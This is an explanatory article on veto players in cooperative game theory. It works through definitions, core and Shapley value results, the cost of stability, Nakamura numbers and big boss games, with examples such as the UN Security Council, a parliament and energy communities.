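# Veto players in cooperative games

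## What a veto player is

In cooperative game theory, a veto player is a player without whom no group can create any value. The usual example is the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution fails if any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it, whatever the other fourteen members do. Businesses can also be veto players. If every product in a market depends on one firm's patent, or every ferry company on an island must use the same harbour, the owner of the patent or harbour can stop everyone else by refusing to take part.

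Cooperative game theory is the part of game theory that deals with players who can make binding agreements. It leaves out most details of who moves when and who offers what to whom. Theorists start from what each group of players could achieve by acting together, then study which groups would hold together and how their members might divide the proceeds. A veto helps its holder in that division, but how much it helps is harder to say and depends largely on the players who have no veto.

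The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), uses the same term for an individual or collective actor, such as a president, a parliamentary chamber or a party in government, who must agree before the status quo can change. His concept concerns which policies can change given the actors' preferences, while the one in cooperative games concerns what a coalition is worth without a given player, and therefore how gains are divided.

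### Coalitions and their value

A cooperative game has a finite set of players N and a value function v, often called the characteristic function. A coalition S is any set of players who agree to act together, and the grand coalition contains every player. The number v(S) is the total worth that S can secure by itself, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition.

*Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2009), a tutorial for engineers, sets out the two assumptions behind this notation. First, the members of a coalition can split its worth in any way they like, as they could with money. Second, the worth of a coalition depends only on who is in it, not on what outsiders do. The second assumption excludes cases such as two rival coalitions selling to the same customers, where what one earns depends on the other.

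A three-player example illustrates most of the definitions. O owns a network, and A and B are two firms that could run services on it. O earns nothing alone, A and B earn nothing without O, and all three together make 1. Three cases differ in how much O and one firm can make together. In the substitutes case, A and B would serve the same customers equally well, so O and either firm make 1. In the additive case, each firm serves a different half of the market, so O and one firm make 1/2. In the complements case, the service needs both firms (say A supplies the content and B the handsets), so nobody makes anything unless all three join.

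| Coalition | Substitutes | Additive | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| O alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone, B alone, or A with B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O with A, or O with B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| O, A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is how much the coalition's value rises when i joins. In the substitutes case, A contributes 1 when it joins O alone, but nothing when it joins O and B, who can already make 1 together.

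A game is monotonic if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever T contains all of S, so adding members never lowers a coalition's value. All three versions of the example are monotonic. Convexity is a stronger property, which requires that v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for every pair of coalitions. Saad and colleagues give an equivalent condition, that a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. The additive and complements cases are convex, but the substitutes case is not, because A's contribution drops from 1 to 0 once B has joined.

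In a simple game, every coalition S is either winning, with v(S) = 1, or losing, with v(S) = 0. In *Simple Games*, a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Shapley (1954) described these as games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". They suit voting, where a bill passes or fails. Some definitions, such as the one in the lecture notes *A Special Class of TU games*, also require that the grand coalition wins and that the game is monotonic, because gaining supporters should not make a proposal fail. The substitutes and complements cases are simple games, but the additive case is not, because it has coalitions worth 1/2.

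In the UN Security Council, each permanent member is a veto player. The course slides *Comparing the Core and Shapley Value in an Example* model the Council with the value function v(S) = 1 if S contains all five permanent members and has at least eight members, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. The Council's real threshold is nine votes, and in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, but the model captures the main point that if even one permanent member is missing, the other fourteen states together have value 0.

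### The definition, and a shortcut

Player i is a veto player if v(S) = 0 for every coalition S that does not contain i. *A New Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Abe, 2018) gives this definition for all games, simple or graded. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) uses the term "necessary player" instead, and writers on voting often use "vetoer".

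For graded games, *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) uses a slightly looser definition, which requires only that no coalition without the player has a positive value, rather than that every such coalition has value zero. The two definitions agree when no coalition has a negative value. Otherwise, the looser one can count a player as a veto player even though some coalitions without that player have negative values.

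Checking the definition directly is laborious, because with n players there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets that leave out player i. In a monotonic game, it is enough to check N∖{i}, the grand coalition without i, because i is a veto player exactly when v(N∖{i}) = 0. In that case, any coalition S without i is contained in N∖{i}, so monotonicity gives 0 = v(∅) ≤ v(S) ≤ v(N∖{i}) = 0, and therefore v(S) = 0.

Textbook treatments often present this shortcut as the definition itself. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham do this in their slides *The Core*, as do Saad and colleagues in their passage on simple games. This is harmless in voting, where monotonicity is natural, but without monotonicity the shortcut can fail, as a three-player example shows. Suppose A makes 1 alone, A and B together make 0 because they quarrel, and O, A and B together make 1 because O keeps the peace. Every other coalition makes 0. Removing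 O from the grand coalition leaves A and B with 0, so O passes the test. But O is not a veto player, because A can make 1 alone.

Fees produce the same effect as quarrels of this sort, in a way that may look less contrived. In *Least cores in energy community games*, Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues (2025) model a group of neighbouring households and firms that produce and consume energy and can share it only through an aggregator, a company that manages the exchanges. The value of a coalition is what its members gain over acting separately. In the simplest version, each user is either a producer with a maximum supply or a consumer with a maximum demand. Any coalition of the aggregator and at least two users is worth the gain per unit times the smaller of total supply and total demand, minus an admission fee for each user.

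Suppose a community has an aggregator, two producers who can each supply one unit, and two consumers who can each take one unit. Each unit exchanged brings a gain of 1, and each user adds a fee of 1/3. The whole community exchanges two units and pays four fees, so it makes 2/3. If any one user drops out, the rest exchange one unit, pay three fees and make 0. By the shortcut, all four users and the aggregator have a veto. By the full definition only the aggregator does, because it can make 1/3 with any one producer and any one consumer by exchanging one unit and paying two fees. Bigi and colleagues prove that with two or more producers and two or more consumers this game is monotonic only if every fee is zero, so even a tiny fee removes the monotonicity that the shortcut relies on.

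### Dictators and null players

A veto lets a player prevent an outcome but does not by itself let the player achieve one. In all three versions of the example, O alone makes 0. A veto player who can also win alone is a dictator. *The topology of simple games* (2025) defines a vetoer as a player who belongs to every winning coalition, a passer as one who makes every coalition he or she joins a winning one, and a dictator as a player who is both. *Computability of simple games* (2011) describes veto players in the same way and also notes that a veto player need not be a dictator.

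The lecture notes on voting games use the word dictator more loosely, for any player who can win alone. Under that usage, a game can have two dictators, neither of whom has a veto because each can win without the other. The stricter sense, which allows at most one dictator, is more useful for studying vetoes.

At the other extreme is the null player, who adds nothing to any coalition: v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. If a game has a dictator, every other player is null. But a player can lack a veto without being null. In the substitutes case, neither A nor B has a veto, but each adds 1 to the coalition {O}. Likewise, no particular temporary member of the Security Council is indispensable, but a resolution needs the votes of several of the ten. A veto player can be null only if every coalition has value 0, because removing a null player leaves a coalition's value unchanged, and any coalition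 without a veto player is worth 0.

### Two kinds of required group

Often a set of players matters in the way a single veto player does, and "the coalition needs this group" can then mean two different things.

A set T of players is a jointly required group if v(S) = 0 for every coalition S that lacks even one member of T. Each member of T is then a veto player. The five permanent members of the Security Council form such a group, as do O, A and B in the complements case. Bigi and colleagues call any game with a jointly required group a veto game.

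A coalition may also need at least one member of a group, no matter which. A set G is a group needed in part if v(S) = 0 for every S that contains nobody from G. In the substitutes and additive cases, A and B form such a group, because O needs one of them but can do without the other. In simple games, such a group is usually called a blocking coalition, and a single vetoer forms a blocking coalition of one. It is easy to confuse a group needed in part with a group whose members are all needed. The lecture notes on voting games describe a blocking coalition in words as one whose members must all give their support, but their formula requires only that the coalition cannot win alone and that outsiders cannot win without at least one of its members. The formula therefore matches a group needed in part.

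The energy community has both kinds of requirement. Leaving fees aside, a coalition needs the aggregator, at least one producer and at least one consumer to make anything. Whether a user has a veto therefore depends on whether anyone else does the same job. In one of the examples by Bigi and colleagues, three producers can supply 1, 2 and 3 units and a single consumer can take 5½. With no fees, the full community makes 5½. It still makes 5 without the smallest producer and 3 without the largest, but it makes nothing without the consumer, so the consumer has a veto, as the aggregator does. If a second consumer joined, neither would have a veto, because a coalition would need only one of them. Likewise, the network owner O has a veto only while nobody else has a network that A and B could use.

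### Dividing the gains

An allocation x gives each player a payoff, and x(S) is the total payoff to the members of S. Cooperative game theory has several ways of picking out reasonable allocations, and three of them recur in work on veto players.

The core is the set of allocations with x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so no coalition could do better by leaving. It can be large or empty. Saad and colleagues give a three-player example in which a single player makes 0, any pair makes 2/3 and all three make 1. Each pair must receive at least 2/3, which leaves at most 1/3 for the remaining player. The three payoffs add up to 1, so each must equal 1/3, and the core contains only the equal split. The core is non-empty here even though no player has a veto. In monotonic simple games, however, the core is non-empty exactly when a veto player exists.

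The nucleolus is a single allocation chosen using each coalition's excess, e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S), which measures how dissatisfied coalition S is with allocation x. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It always exists, and it lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty.

Saad and colleagues illustrate it with a case from the Babylonian Talmud, in which a man dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300. Let the value of a coalition of claimants be whatever remains of the estate after the others have taken their full claims, or 0 if nothing remains. The Talmud's divisions, which long puzzled scholars, are the nucleolus of this game:

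| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | Veto players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | all three |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 | the two larger claimants |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 | the largest claimant |

The last column follows from the value function. With an estate of 100, any two claimants get nothing once the third has taken up to its full claim, so all three have a veto. With an estate of 300, the two smaller claimants together get nothing once the largest has taken everything, but any pair that includes the largest gets something. The largest claimant is then the only veto player and gets half of the estate.

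The Shapley value also gives one allocation per game. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. With n players in the game and s players in the coalition S, the payoff to player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The intuition is a queue. The players arrive in random order, each receives his or her marginal contribution to those already there, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the players ahead of i are exactly the members of S. Shapley also showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: it pays out exactly v(N), it treats interchangeable players alike, it gives a null player nothing, and the payoffs in the sum of two games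 are the sums of the payoffs in each.

The network owner, O, is equally likely to arrive first, second or third. O adds nothing when arriving first. When O arrives third, A and B are already there but have a value of 0 without O, so O adds 1. The three cases differ only in what O adds when arriving second.

| | Substitutes | Additive | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| O adds, arriving first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
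| O adds, arriving second | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| O adds, arriving third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of O | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value of A, and of B | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

O has the same veto in every column, and the total is always 1, yet O's payoff in the substitutes case is twice that in the complements case. Veto status alone therefore does not determine a player's payoff. Knowing exactly who needs whom is not enough either. In both the substitutes and additive cases, a coalition needs O and at least one user to create any value, but O receives 2/3 in the substitutes case and 1/2 in the additive case. The difference depends on how much a second user adds once O has the first.

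Unanimity games give another way to see this. The unanimity game of a set T has u(S) = 1 if S contains all of T, and 0 otherwise, so every member of T has a veto and everyone else is a null player. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) records that the Shapley value of this game gives each member of T an equal share, which is 1/3 each in the complements case. By a standard result, every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, one for each set T. The weight of T, called its Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the value that arises only when all of T is present. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of T.

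A set that leaves out a veto player has a dividend of zero. O therefore shares in every nonzero dividend, and the size of its share depends on how many others are in the set. In the additive case, the sets {O, A} and {O, B} each have a dividend of 1/2, and O receives half of each, for a total of 1/2. In the substitutes case, each pair has a dividend of 1, and the set of all three has a dividend of −1, which corrects for counting the same market twice. O receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. User A receives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, because A shares in only one positive dividend and a third of the correction is subtracted.

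The Shapley value is not always stable. In the substitutes case, it gives O and A a total of 5/6, but they could make 1 without B, so the allocation is not in the core. In convex games, including the additive and complements cases, the Shapley value is always in the core. Bigi and colleagues raise the same concern about instability in energy communities, where the Shapley value is a common rule for sharing rewards but can give some members a reason to quit.

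## Veto players and stable divisions in win-or-lose games

A simple game has a stable division of its prize only if at least one player holds a veto, and the veto players then share the whole prize. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) call this a folklore result, one that specialists all know but credit to nobody. Game theorists call a simple game with a veto player "weak" or "collegial". "Weak" can mislead, because these are the games that have stable divisions.

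### The core theorem

Let v be a monotonic simple game whose grand coalition wins, so that the players have a prize of 1 to divide. The core is non-empty exactly when some player has a veto. It then consists of all the ways to divide the prize among the veto players, with nothing for anyone else.

*Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) gives a short argument for the harder half of the proof, that the core is nonempty only if there is a veto player. Let x be any allocation in the core. Nobody's payoff is negative, because every player can make at least 0 alone. The payoffs add up to 1, so some player i gets a positive amount. The members of any coalition S without i get at most 1 − xᵢ in total, which is less than 1. If S were a winning coalition, its members could leave and make 1, and x would not be in the core. Every coalition without i therefore loses, so i has a veto. The same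 argument applies to anyone with a positive payoff, so players without a veto get nothing in the core.

For the other half, suppose the veto players divide the whole prize among themselves and nobody gets a negative payoff. A winning coalition contains every veto player, so its members already have 1, which is all they could make by leaving. A losing coalition could make only 0. So no coalition gains by leaving, and the division is in the core.

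In the substitutes case, where the network owner O needs only one of the firms A and B, the core therefore contains only the division that gives 1 to O and 0 to each firm. In the complements case, where all three players have a veto, every division is in the core. If the Security Council had a prize to share, every core division would give all of it to the five permanent members, even though they cannot pass a resolution without some of the other ten.

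Neither half of the proof uses monotonicity, provided that "veto player" has its full definition. With the shortcut test, v(N∖{i}) = 0, the theorem can fail without monotonicity. In the earlier game where A makes 1 alone but quarrels with B, no pair makes anything, so all three players pass the test. The theorem as Jackson and colleagues word it in their slides would then put every division in the core. But A can leave and make 1 alone, so the only stable division gives everything to A.

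The result looks extreme, but undercutting explains it. Suppose O gets 0.9 and A gets 0.1 in the substitutes case. B has nothing, so O and B could leave and take 0.95 and 0.05. A could then offer O a slightly better deal, and so on until neither firm gets anything. A and B could stop this by agreeing that neither will deal with O for less than, for example, 0.2. The core ignores such pacts because it depends only on what a coalition can make by itself, which is 0 for A and B, and not on what it can prevent. This is the main reason to doubt that the core predicts what people would actually agree on.

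### A parliament with $100 million to share

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a parliament of four parties, A, B, C and D, which hold 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats. The parties vote on a $100 million spending bill and on how much of the money each will control. If the bill fails, nobody gets anything.

| | 51 votes needed | 80 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest winning coalitions | AB, AC, AD, BCD | ABC, ABD |
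| Veto players | none | A and B |
| Core | empty | every division between A and B |
| Shapley value of A | $50m | $41.67m |
| Shapley value of B | $16.67m | $41.67m |
| Shapley value of C, and of D | $16.67m | $8.33m |

Under majority rule, B, C and D can pass the bill without A, so a stable division must give them the full $100 million and A nothing. But then one of the three gets at most $33.33 million, and A and that player can pass a bill that gives both of them more. So no division is stable.

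The parties could go on making and breaking deals indefinitely. If they start from the Shapley value, A and B together get $66.67 million, so they leave and split the full $100 million 75 to 25. C, who now has nothing, offers to settle for 20 if A takes 80. B, C and D then have only 20 between them, so they exclude A and take 40, 30 and 30 respectively. A now has nothing and offers D 35, keeping 65. Each deal is better for everyone who joins it, but another group can then improve on it.

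With an 80% rule, A and B belong to every winning coalition, and any division of the money between them is stable, even 99 to 1. C and D get nothing in a stable division, even though A and B need one of them to pass the bill. The Shapley value is still outside the core, because it gives A, B and C a total of $91.67 million, and they could make $100 million without D.

The stricter rule gives A a veto but lowers A's Shapley value from $50 million to $41.67 million. Under majority rule, A could choose any one of three partners. Under the 80% rule, A always needs B, so B gains far more than A from the change.

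### Graded values

Even when coalitions can have any value, a veto player guarantees a stable division as long as no coalition is worth more than the grand coalition. One such division gives everything to a veto player i. Any coalition that contains i then gets v(N), which is at least what it could make by leaving, and any coalition without i could make only 0. Other divisions may be stable too, and in many of them players without a veto get a share.

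The condition is weaker than monotonicity, but it is necessary. In the energy community of Bigi and colleagues, with a gain of 1 for each unit exchanged and a fee of 1/3 for each user, the core can be empty although the aggregator has a veto. With an aggregator, two producers and one consumer, the community exchanges one unit, pays three fees and makes 0. Without one of the producers, it makes 1/3. The aggregator, the consumer and one producer will therefore leave unless they get 1/3 in total, and the other producer will not pay them to stay.

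A game with graded values can have a core even when nobody has a veto, as in the airport game in Jackson and colleagues' slides. Several cities need runways, and larger aircraft need longer, more expensive ones. If cities build one airport together, they pay only for the longest runway any of them needs. A coalition's value is the money it saves compared with building separately. Suppose a small, a medium and a large city need runways that cost $10 million, $20 million and $30 million. The small city saves $10 million with either of the others, the medium and large cities save $20 million together, and all three save $30 million. Any two cities can save money without the third, so nobody has a veto.

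The game is convex, and every convex game has a nonempty core. Lining the players up in any order and paying each one what it adds to those ahead of it gives a division in the core. If only the members of a coalition line up, in the same order, each has the same players or fewer ahead of it, so by convexity it adds no more than it did in the full line. The coalition therefore makes no more by itself than its members already get in total. If the small city comes first, then the medium one and then the large one, they get 0, $10 million and $20 million, and no city or pair of cities can do better alone.

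In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved a general test for whether a core is non-empty. Suppose each player has one day to split among coalitions, and a coalition that meets for a third of the day earns a third of its value. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition would earn by meeting all day. Endriss sums this up as "grand coalition beats dividing time over coalitions". In the airport game, the cities save $20 million if each pair meets for half a day, and $30 million if they all meet all day. A veto player is enough to make the core non-empty because every coalition that earns anything uses some of that player's one day, so no timetable can earn more than the best single coalition.

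There is a sense in which vetoes are still present in every game with a core. Derks (1987), in *Decomposition of Games with Non-empty Core into Veto-Controlled Simple Games*, gave a method for writing any non-negative game with a core as a weighted sum of simple games that each have a veto player. Abe proves the equivalence for games in which no coalition has a negative value and single players make 0. Such a game has a core exactly when it is a sum, with positive weights, of simple games that each have a veto player and a winning grand coalition. The airport game is equivalent to three separate prizes of $10 million:

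| Coalition | Prize for the large city with any other | Prize for the medium and large cities | Prize for the small and medium cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Small and large | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Medium and large | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Giving each prize to one of its veto players produces a stable division of the total. If the large city takes the first two prizes and the medium city takes the third, the large city gets $20 million, the medium city $10 million and the small city nothing, as in the division above. If the medium city instead takes the second prize and the small city the third, each city gets $10 million, which is also stable.

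### Paying for stability

If no player has a veto, an outsider can still make a simple game stable with money. In Bachrach and colleagues' model, the outsider, such as a government, adds a sum Δ to the value of the grand coalition on condition that everyone stays in it. The cost of stability is the smallest Δ that makes the core non-empty.

In the three-player majority game, any two players can win the prize of 1, so a division is stable only if each pair gets at least 1. Adding the requirements for the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players must get at least 3/2 in total. The prize is 1, so a stable division needs a subsidy of at least 1/2. A subsidy of 1/2 is enough, because each player can then get 1/2. Bachrach and colleagues show that when n players have one vote each and a coalition needs k votes to win, the smallest sufficient subsidy, called the cost of stability, is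 n/k − 1. With 100 voters, it is about 0.96 of the prize if 51 votes are needed, 0.49 if 67 are needed, 0.01 if 99 are needed and 0 if all 100 are needed.

The parliament needs a larger subsidy than the three-player game. Under majority rule, the cheapest stable arrangement gives A $66.67 million and the others $33.33 million each, for a total of $166.67 million. No smaller total is stable, because A could spend a third of the day with each of the other parties, and B, C and D could spend the remaining two thirds together, which would earn $166.67 million by the timetable test. The outsider must therefore add $66.67 million. Raising the threshold to 80 votes makes the subsidy unnecessary, but C and D then receive nothing instead of $33.33 million each.

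The subsidy can exceed the prize. Bachrach and colleagues use finite geometries to construct games that need large subsidies. In the smallest such game, seven players form seven groups of three, every player belongs to three groups, and any two groups share a member. A coalition wins if it contains one of the groups. Each group must get at least 1, and adding the seven requirements counts each player's payoff three times, so the total must be at least 7/3. The subsidy is 4/3 for a prize of 1. They also prove that when separate coalitions never lose by merging, the subsidy in an n-player game is at most √n − 1 times the value of the grand coalition.

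With weighted votes, it is easy to find out whether any subsidy is needed by checking each player for a veto. Working out how much is needed is much harder. Bachrach and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete when the weights can be large numbers, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also give a fast way to approximate the amount as closely as one likes.

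### Voting over alternatives

Many committees choose among policies and have no money to divide. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and one alternative dominates another if every member of some winning coalition prefers it. The core is the set of alternatives that no other dominates. Schofield, Grofman and Feld (2013), in *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games*, describe core alternatives as outcomes that "once in place cannot be overturned".

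The Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found how many alternatives a voting rule can handle before the core may be empty. The limit depends on what is now called the Nakamura number, the size of the smallest collection of winning coalitions with no member in common. If a player has a veto, every winning coalition contains that player, so no such collection exists and the number is infinite by convention. Nakamura's theorem applies to a finite set of alternatives and voters whose own preferences contain no cycles. The core is non-empty for every possible set of such preferences exactly when there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) restates and extends the theorem.

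In the parliament under majority rule, any two winning coalitions overlap, but AB, AC and BCD have no member in common. The Nakamura number is therefore 3, and three bills are enough to cause trouble. Call them P, Q and R, and suppose the parties rank them like this:

| Party | Seats | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | R | Q | P |
| B | 25 | Q | P | R |
| C | 15 | P | R | Q |
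| D | 15 | P | R | Q |

A and B prefer Q to P, so Q beats P with 70 votes. A, C and D prefer R to Q, so R beats Q with 75. B, C and D prefer P to R, so P beats R with 55. Whichever bill the parliament adopts, a majority prefers another, so the core is empty.

The same method works for any rule without a veto player. It uses a smallest collection of winning coalitions with no common member and places the same number of alternatives in a circle. It then matches each coalition with a different alternative, which the coalition's members prefer to the one before it. Every voter is missing from at least one coalition, so these preferences leave a gap in the circle where that voter's consistent ranking can start.

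Voting cycles cannot occur when there are fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. A cycle through m alternatives needs m winning coalitions, one for each step. If m is smaller than the Nakamura number, those coalitions share a member, who would have to prefer each alternative in the cycle to the one before it. No voter with consistent preferences can do that. If the game has a veto player, that player belongs to every winning coalition, so the same argument rules out cycles of any length.

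If no player has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most the number of players, as Kumabe and Mihara note in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011). This is because we can pick, for each player, a winning coalition that excludes that player, and nobody belongs to all of these coalitions. When votes are equal, the core is always non-empty if the number of alternatives, multiplied by the number of votes a proposal can do without, is less than the number of voters. Ishikawa and Nakamura derive this rule from their own theorem, though Polishchuk had already proved it. For example, a committee of nine that needs six votes can do without three, so its core is always non-empty with two alternatives but can be empty with three. If the committee needs eight votes, its core is always non-empty with up to eight alternatives.

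Requiring nearly everyone's consent therefore helps, but it does not replace a veto when there are many alternatives, as there are when people divide money. Suppose four people share 12 coins, and three votes are enough to change the division. Starting from 0, 2, 4 and 6, the first three can vote to take all 6 coins from the fourth and keep 2 more each, which gives 2, 4, 6 and 0. Another three can then take 6 coins from the third person in the same way. After four such votes, the division is back where it started. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) also constructs a cycle under a rule that requires all votes but one. It argues that cycles under such strict rules may be a more serious problem than they appear in calculations that treat all patterns of preferences as equally likely.

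Policies often vary by degree, such as the level of a tax or the size of a budget, so there are infinitely many alternatives. Nakamura's limit then applies to the number of separate issues. Keiding and Peleg (1999), in *Stable Voting Procedures for Committees in Economic Environments*, consider voters whose preferences are continuous and convex, meaning roughly that small changes in policy matter little and that compromises are never worse than both extremes. Without a veto player, a core is guaranteed only if the number of issues is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. Majority rule usually has a Nakamura number of 3, so it guarantees a core with one issue but not with two. With a veto player, a core exists for any number of issues.

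### The price of a veto

A veto removes cycles because the veto player's favourite alternative can never lose. Every winning coalition includes that player, who will not vote against the favourite. If the favourite is already in place, it stays even if everyone else wants a change. In the parliament under the 80% rule, A could keep bill R in force even though the other three parties, with 55 seats between them, prefer P.

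An example from Keiding and Peleg shows how much can then depend on where a committee starts. Player 1 has two votes, players 2 and 3 have one vote each, and a decision needs three votes, so player 1 has a veto. Player 1 could be the chair of a committee that sets spending between 0 and 1 on each of two projects. The chair wants to spend as little as possible. Players 2 and 3 both want to spend more, but player 2 cares twice as much about the first project and player 3 twice as much about the second.

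The core contains only two outcomes, spending nothing on either project and funding both in full. If the committee spends nothing, the chair blocks any increase. If it funds both projects in full, the chair cannot make a cut because neither of the other members will agree to one. At any level in between, the chair can offer one of them a little more for that member's preferred project in return for a larger cut to the other project. A veto therefore lets the chair keep a preferred outcome once it is in place, but does not guarantee that the committee will reach it.

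The European Union faces a version of this trade-off in foreign policy, where most decisions need unanimity, so each of its 27 members has a veto. In September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, eleven members, including France, Germany and Spain, asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to explore more use of qualified-majority voting, under which no single state can block a decision. They still wanted consensus where possible, but warned that a culture of consensus that prevents action would leave the EU with "legitimacy but no strength". They also proposed more use of constructive abstention, which lets a state stand aside without blocking the others, and asked members not to link foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes. A state can use such links to demand something in return for its consent, as the veto players in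 the core theorem do.

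## Games with one indispensable player

In a simple game with only one veto player, that player gets the whole prize in every stable division. In games where coalitions can have more than two values, the other players can get a share too, and its size depends on what each of them adds. In 1988 Muto, Nakayama, Potters and Tijs described a class of games, which they called big boss games, in which this share has an exact limit that can be found with a few subtractions.

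### The three conditions

Let Mᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is what the group loses if player i alone leaves. A game is a big boss game with O as the boss if it meets three conditions:

- The game is monotonic.
- O is a veto player.
- For every coalition S that contains O, v(N) − v(S) is at least the sum of Mᵢ over the players outside S.

Game theorists call everyone except the boss a weak player. Under the third condition, when weak players leave together, the group loses at least as much as the sum of what it would lose if each left alone.

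A landlord with several workers is a standard case. Suppose a field yields 6 sacks of grain with one worker, 10 with two and 12 with three, and the workers have no other land. If one of the three workers leaves, the group loses 2 sacks, so Mᵢ is 2 for each worker. The group loses 6 sacks if two leave and 12 if all three leave, which is more than the sums of their Mᵢ, 4 and 6. The third condition holds on any farm where each extra worker adds no more than the one before.

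The trade in information has the same structure. Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players in Big Boss*, give the example of one trader with information that several others want. Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer (2000), in *Cones of Games arising from Market Entry Problems*, instead make the boss the one who lacks information. Their entrepreneur is considering two markets, each equally likely to be good or bad. The first brings in 20 if it is good and loses 40 if it is bad, and the second brings in 100 or loses 110. Without advice, entering either market loses money on average, so the entrepreneur stays out and makes 0.

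Three informants can help an entrepreneur decide whether to enter two markets. The first knows the state of the first market, the third knows the state of the second, and the second informant knows both. An entrepreneur who enters a market only when it is good expects to make 10 from the first and 50 from the second. With the second informant, or with the first and third together, the entrepreneur therefore expects to make 60. Any two informants together know the state of both markets, so losing one informant does not reduce this amount, and every Mᵢ is 0.

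Bankruptcy problems can also have a boss, such as the largest claimant in the Talmud's example with an estate of 300. The other two claimants contribute 100 and 200. If both leave, the group loses exactly 300, the sum of their contributions, so the third condition holds with equality.

Of the three network games, the substitutes and additive cases are big boss games, but the complements case is not. With complements, the group loses 1 if either firm leaves, so the two firms' contributions add up to 2, but the group loses only 1 if both leave.

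### A core shaped like a box

In any stable division of a game with a boss, a weak player i gets at least 0, which is what i makes alone, and at most Mᵢ. If i got more than Mᵢ, the other players would have less than v(N∖{i}) in total and would do better to leave without i.

In a big boss game, any division that respects these two limits is stable. Take a coalition S that contains O. The players outside S get at most the sum of their Mᵢ, so the members of S get at least v(N) minus that sum. By the third condition, this is at least v(S), so they cannot gain by leaving. A coalition without O cannot gain either, because it makes 0. The core is therefore a box with one side, from 0 to Mᵢ, for each weak player i, and O gets the rest.

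On the farm, each worker can get from 0 to 2 sacks, whatever the other two get, and the landlord gets between 6 and 12. In the substitutes case, both contributions are 0, so the box is a single point and O gets 1. In the additive case, A and B can each get between 0 and 1/2, so O can get between 0 and 1.

The nucleolus is the midpoint of the box. A weak player i with payoff xᵢ is xᵢ better off than when alone, and the others together are Mᵢ − xᵢ better off than they would be without i. The smaller of these two gains is largest when xᵢ = Mᵢ/2. If every weak player i gets Mᵢ/2, the third condition ensures that no other coalition gains less than the smallest of these gains. So each weak player i gets Mᵢ/2 and O gets v(N) − ½ΣMᵢ, where the sum runs over the weak players. This gives (1, 0, 0) in the substitutes case, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the additive case, and 9 sacks for the landlord and 1 for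 each worker on the farm.

The workers could do better as a union. If they negotiate as one player, the field yields nothing without that player, so both sides have a veto. The nucleolus then gives each side 6 sacks, double the 3 that the workers get in total without a union.

### The boss's Shapley value

The queue of arriving players gives a quick way to calculate the Shapley value of any veto player O, in a big boss game or not. The players ahead of O can make nothing without O, so O's arrival adds the full worth of the coalition they form together. The landlord is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three workers ahead, so the landlord's Shapley value is (0 + 6 + 10 + 12)/4 = 7 sacks.

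Reversing a queue swaps the players ahead of O with those behind. A queue and its reverse are equally likely, so any set R of users is as likely to be ahead of O as the set R′ of all other users. O's Shapley value is therefore the average, over all queues, of ½[v({O} ∪ R) + v({O} ∪ R′)], where R is the set of users ahead of O.

Suppose that O makes nothing alone, and split the users into any two groups. If the users' contributions add up, the amounts O would make with each group separately total v(N), so O gets exactly half of v(N). This holds for any number of users, however unequal they are. If users substitute for one another, the two amounts total at least v(N) and O gets at least half. If they complement one another, the two amounts total at most v(N) and O gets at most half. The owner's shares of 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 in the three network games fit this pattern. If contributions add up but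 the owner can make an amount c alone, the owner keeps c and gets half of the rest.

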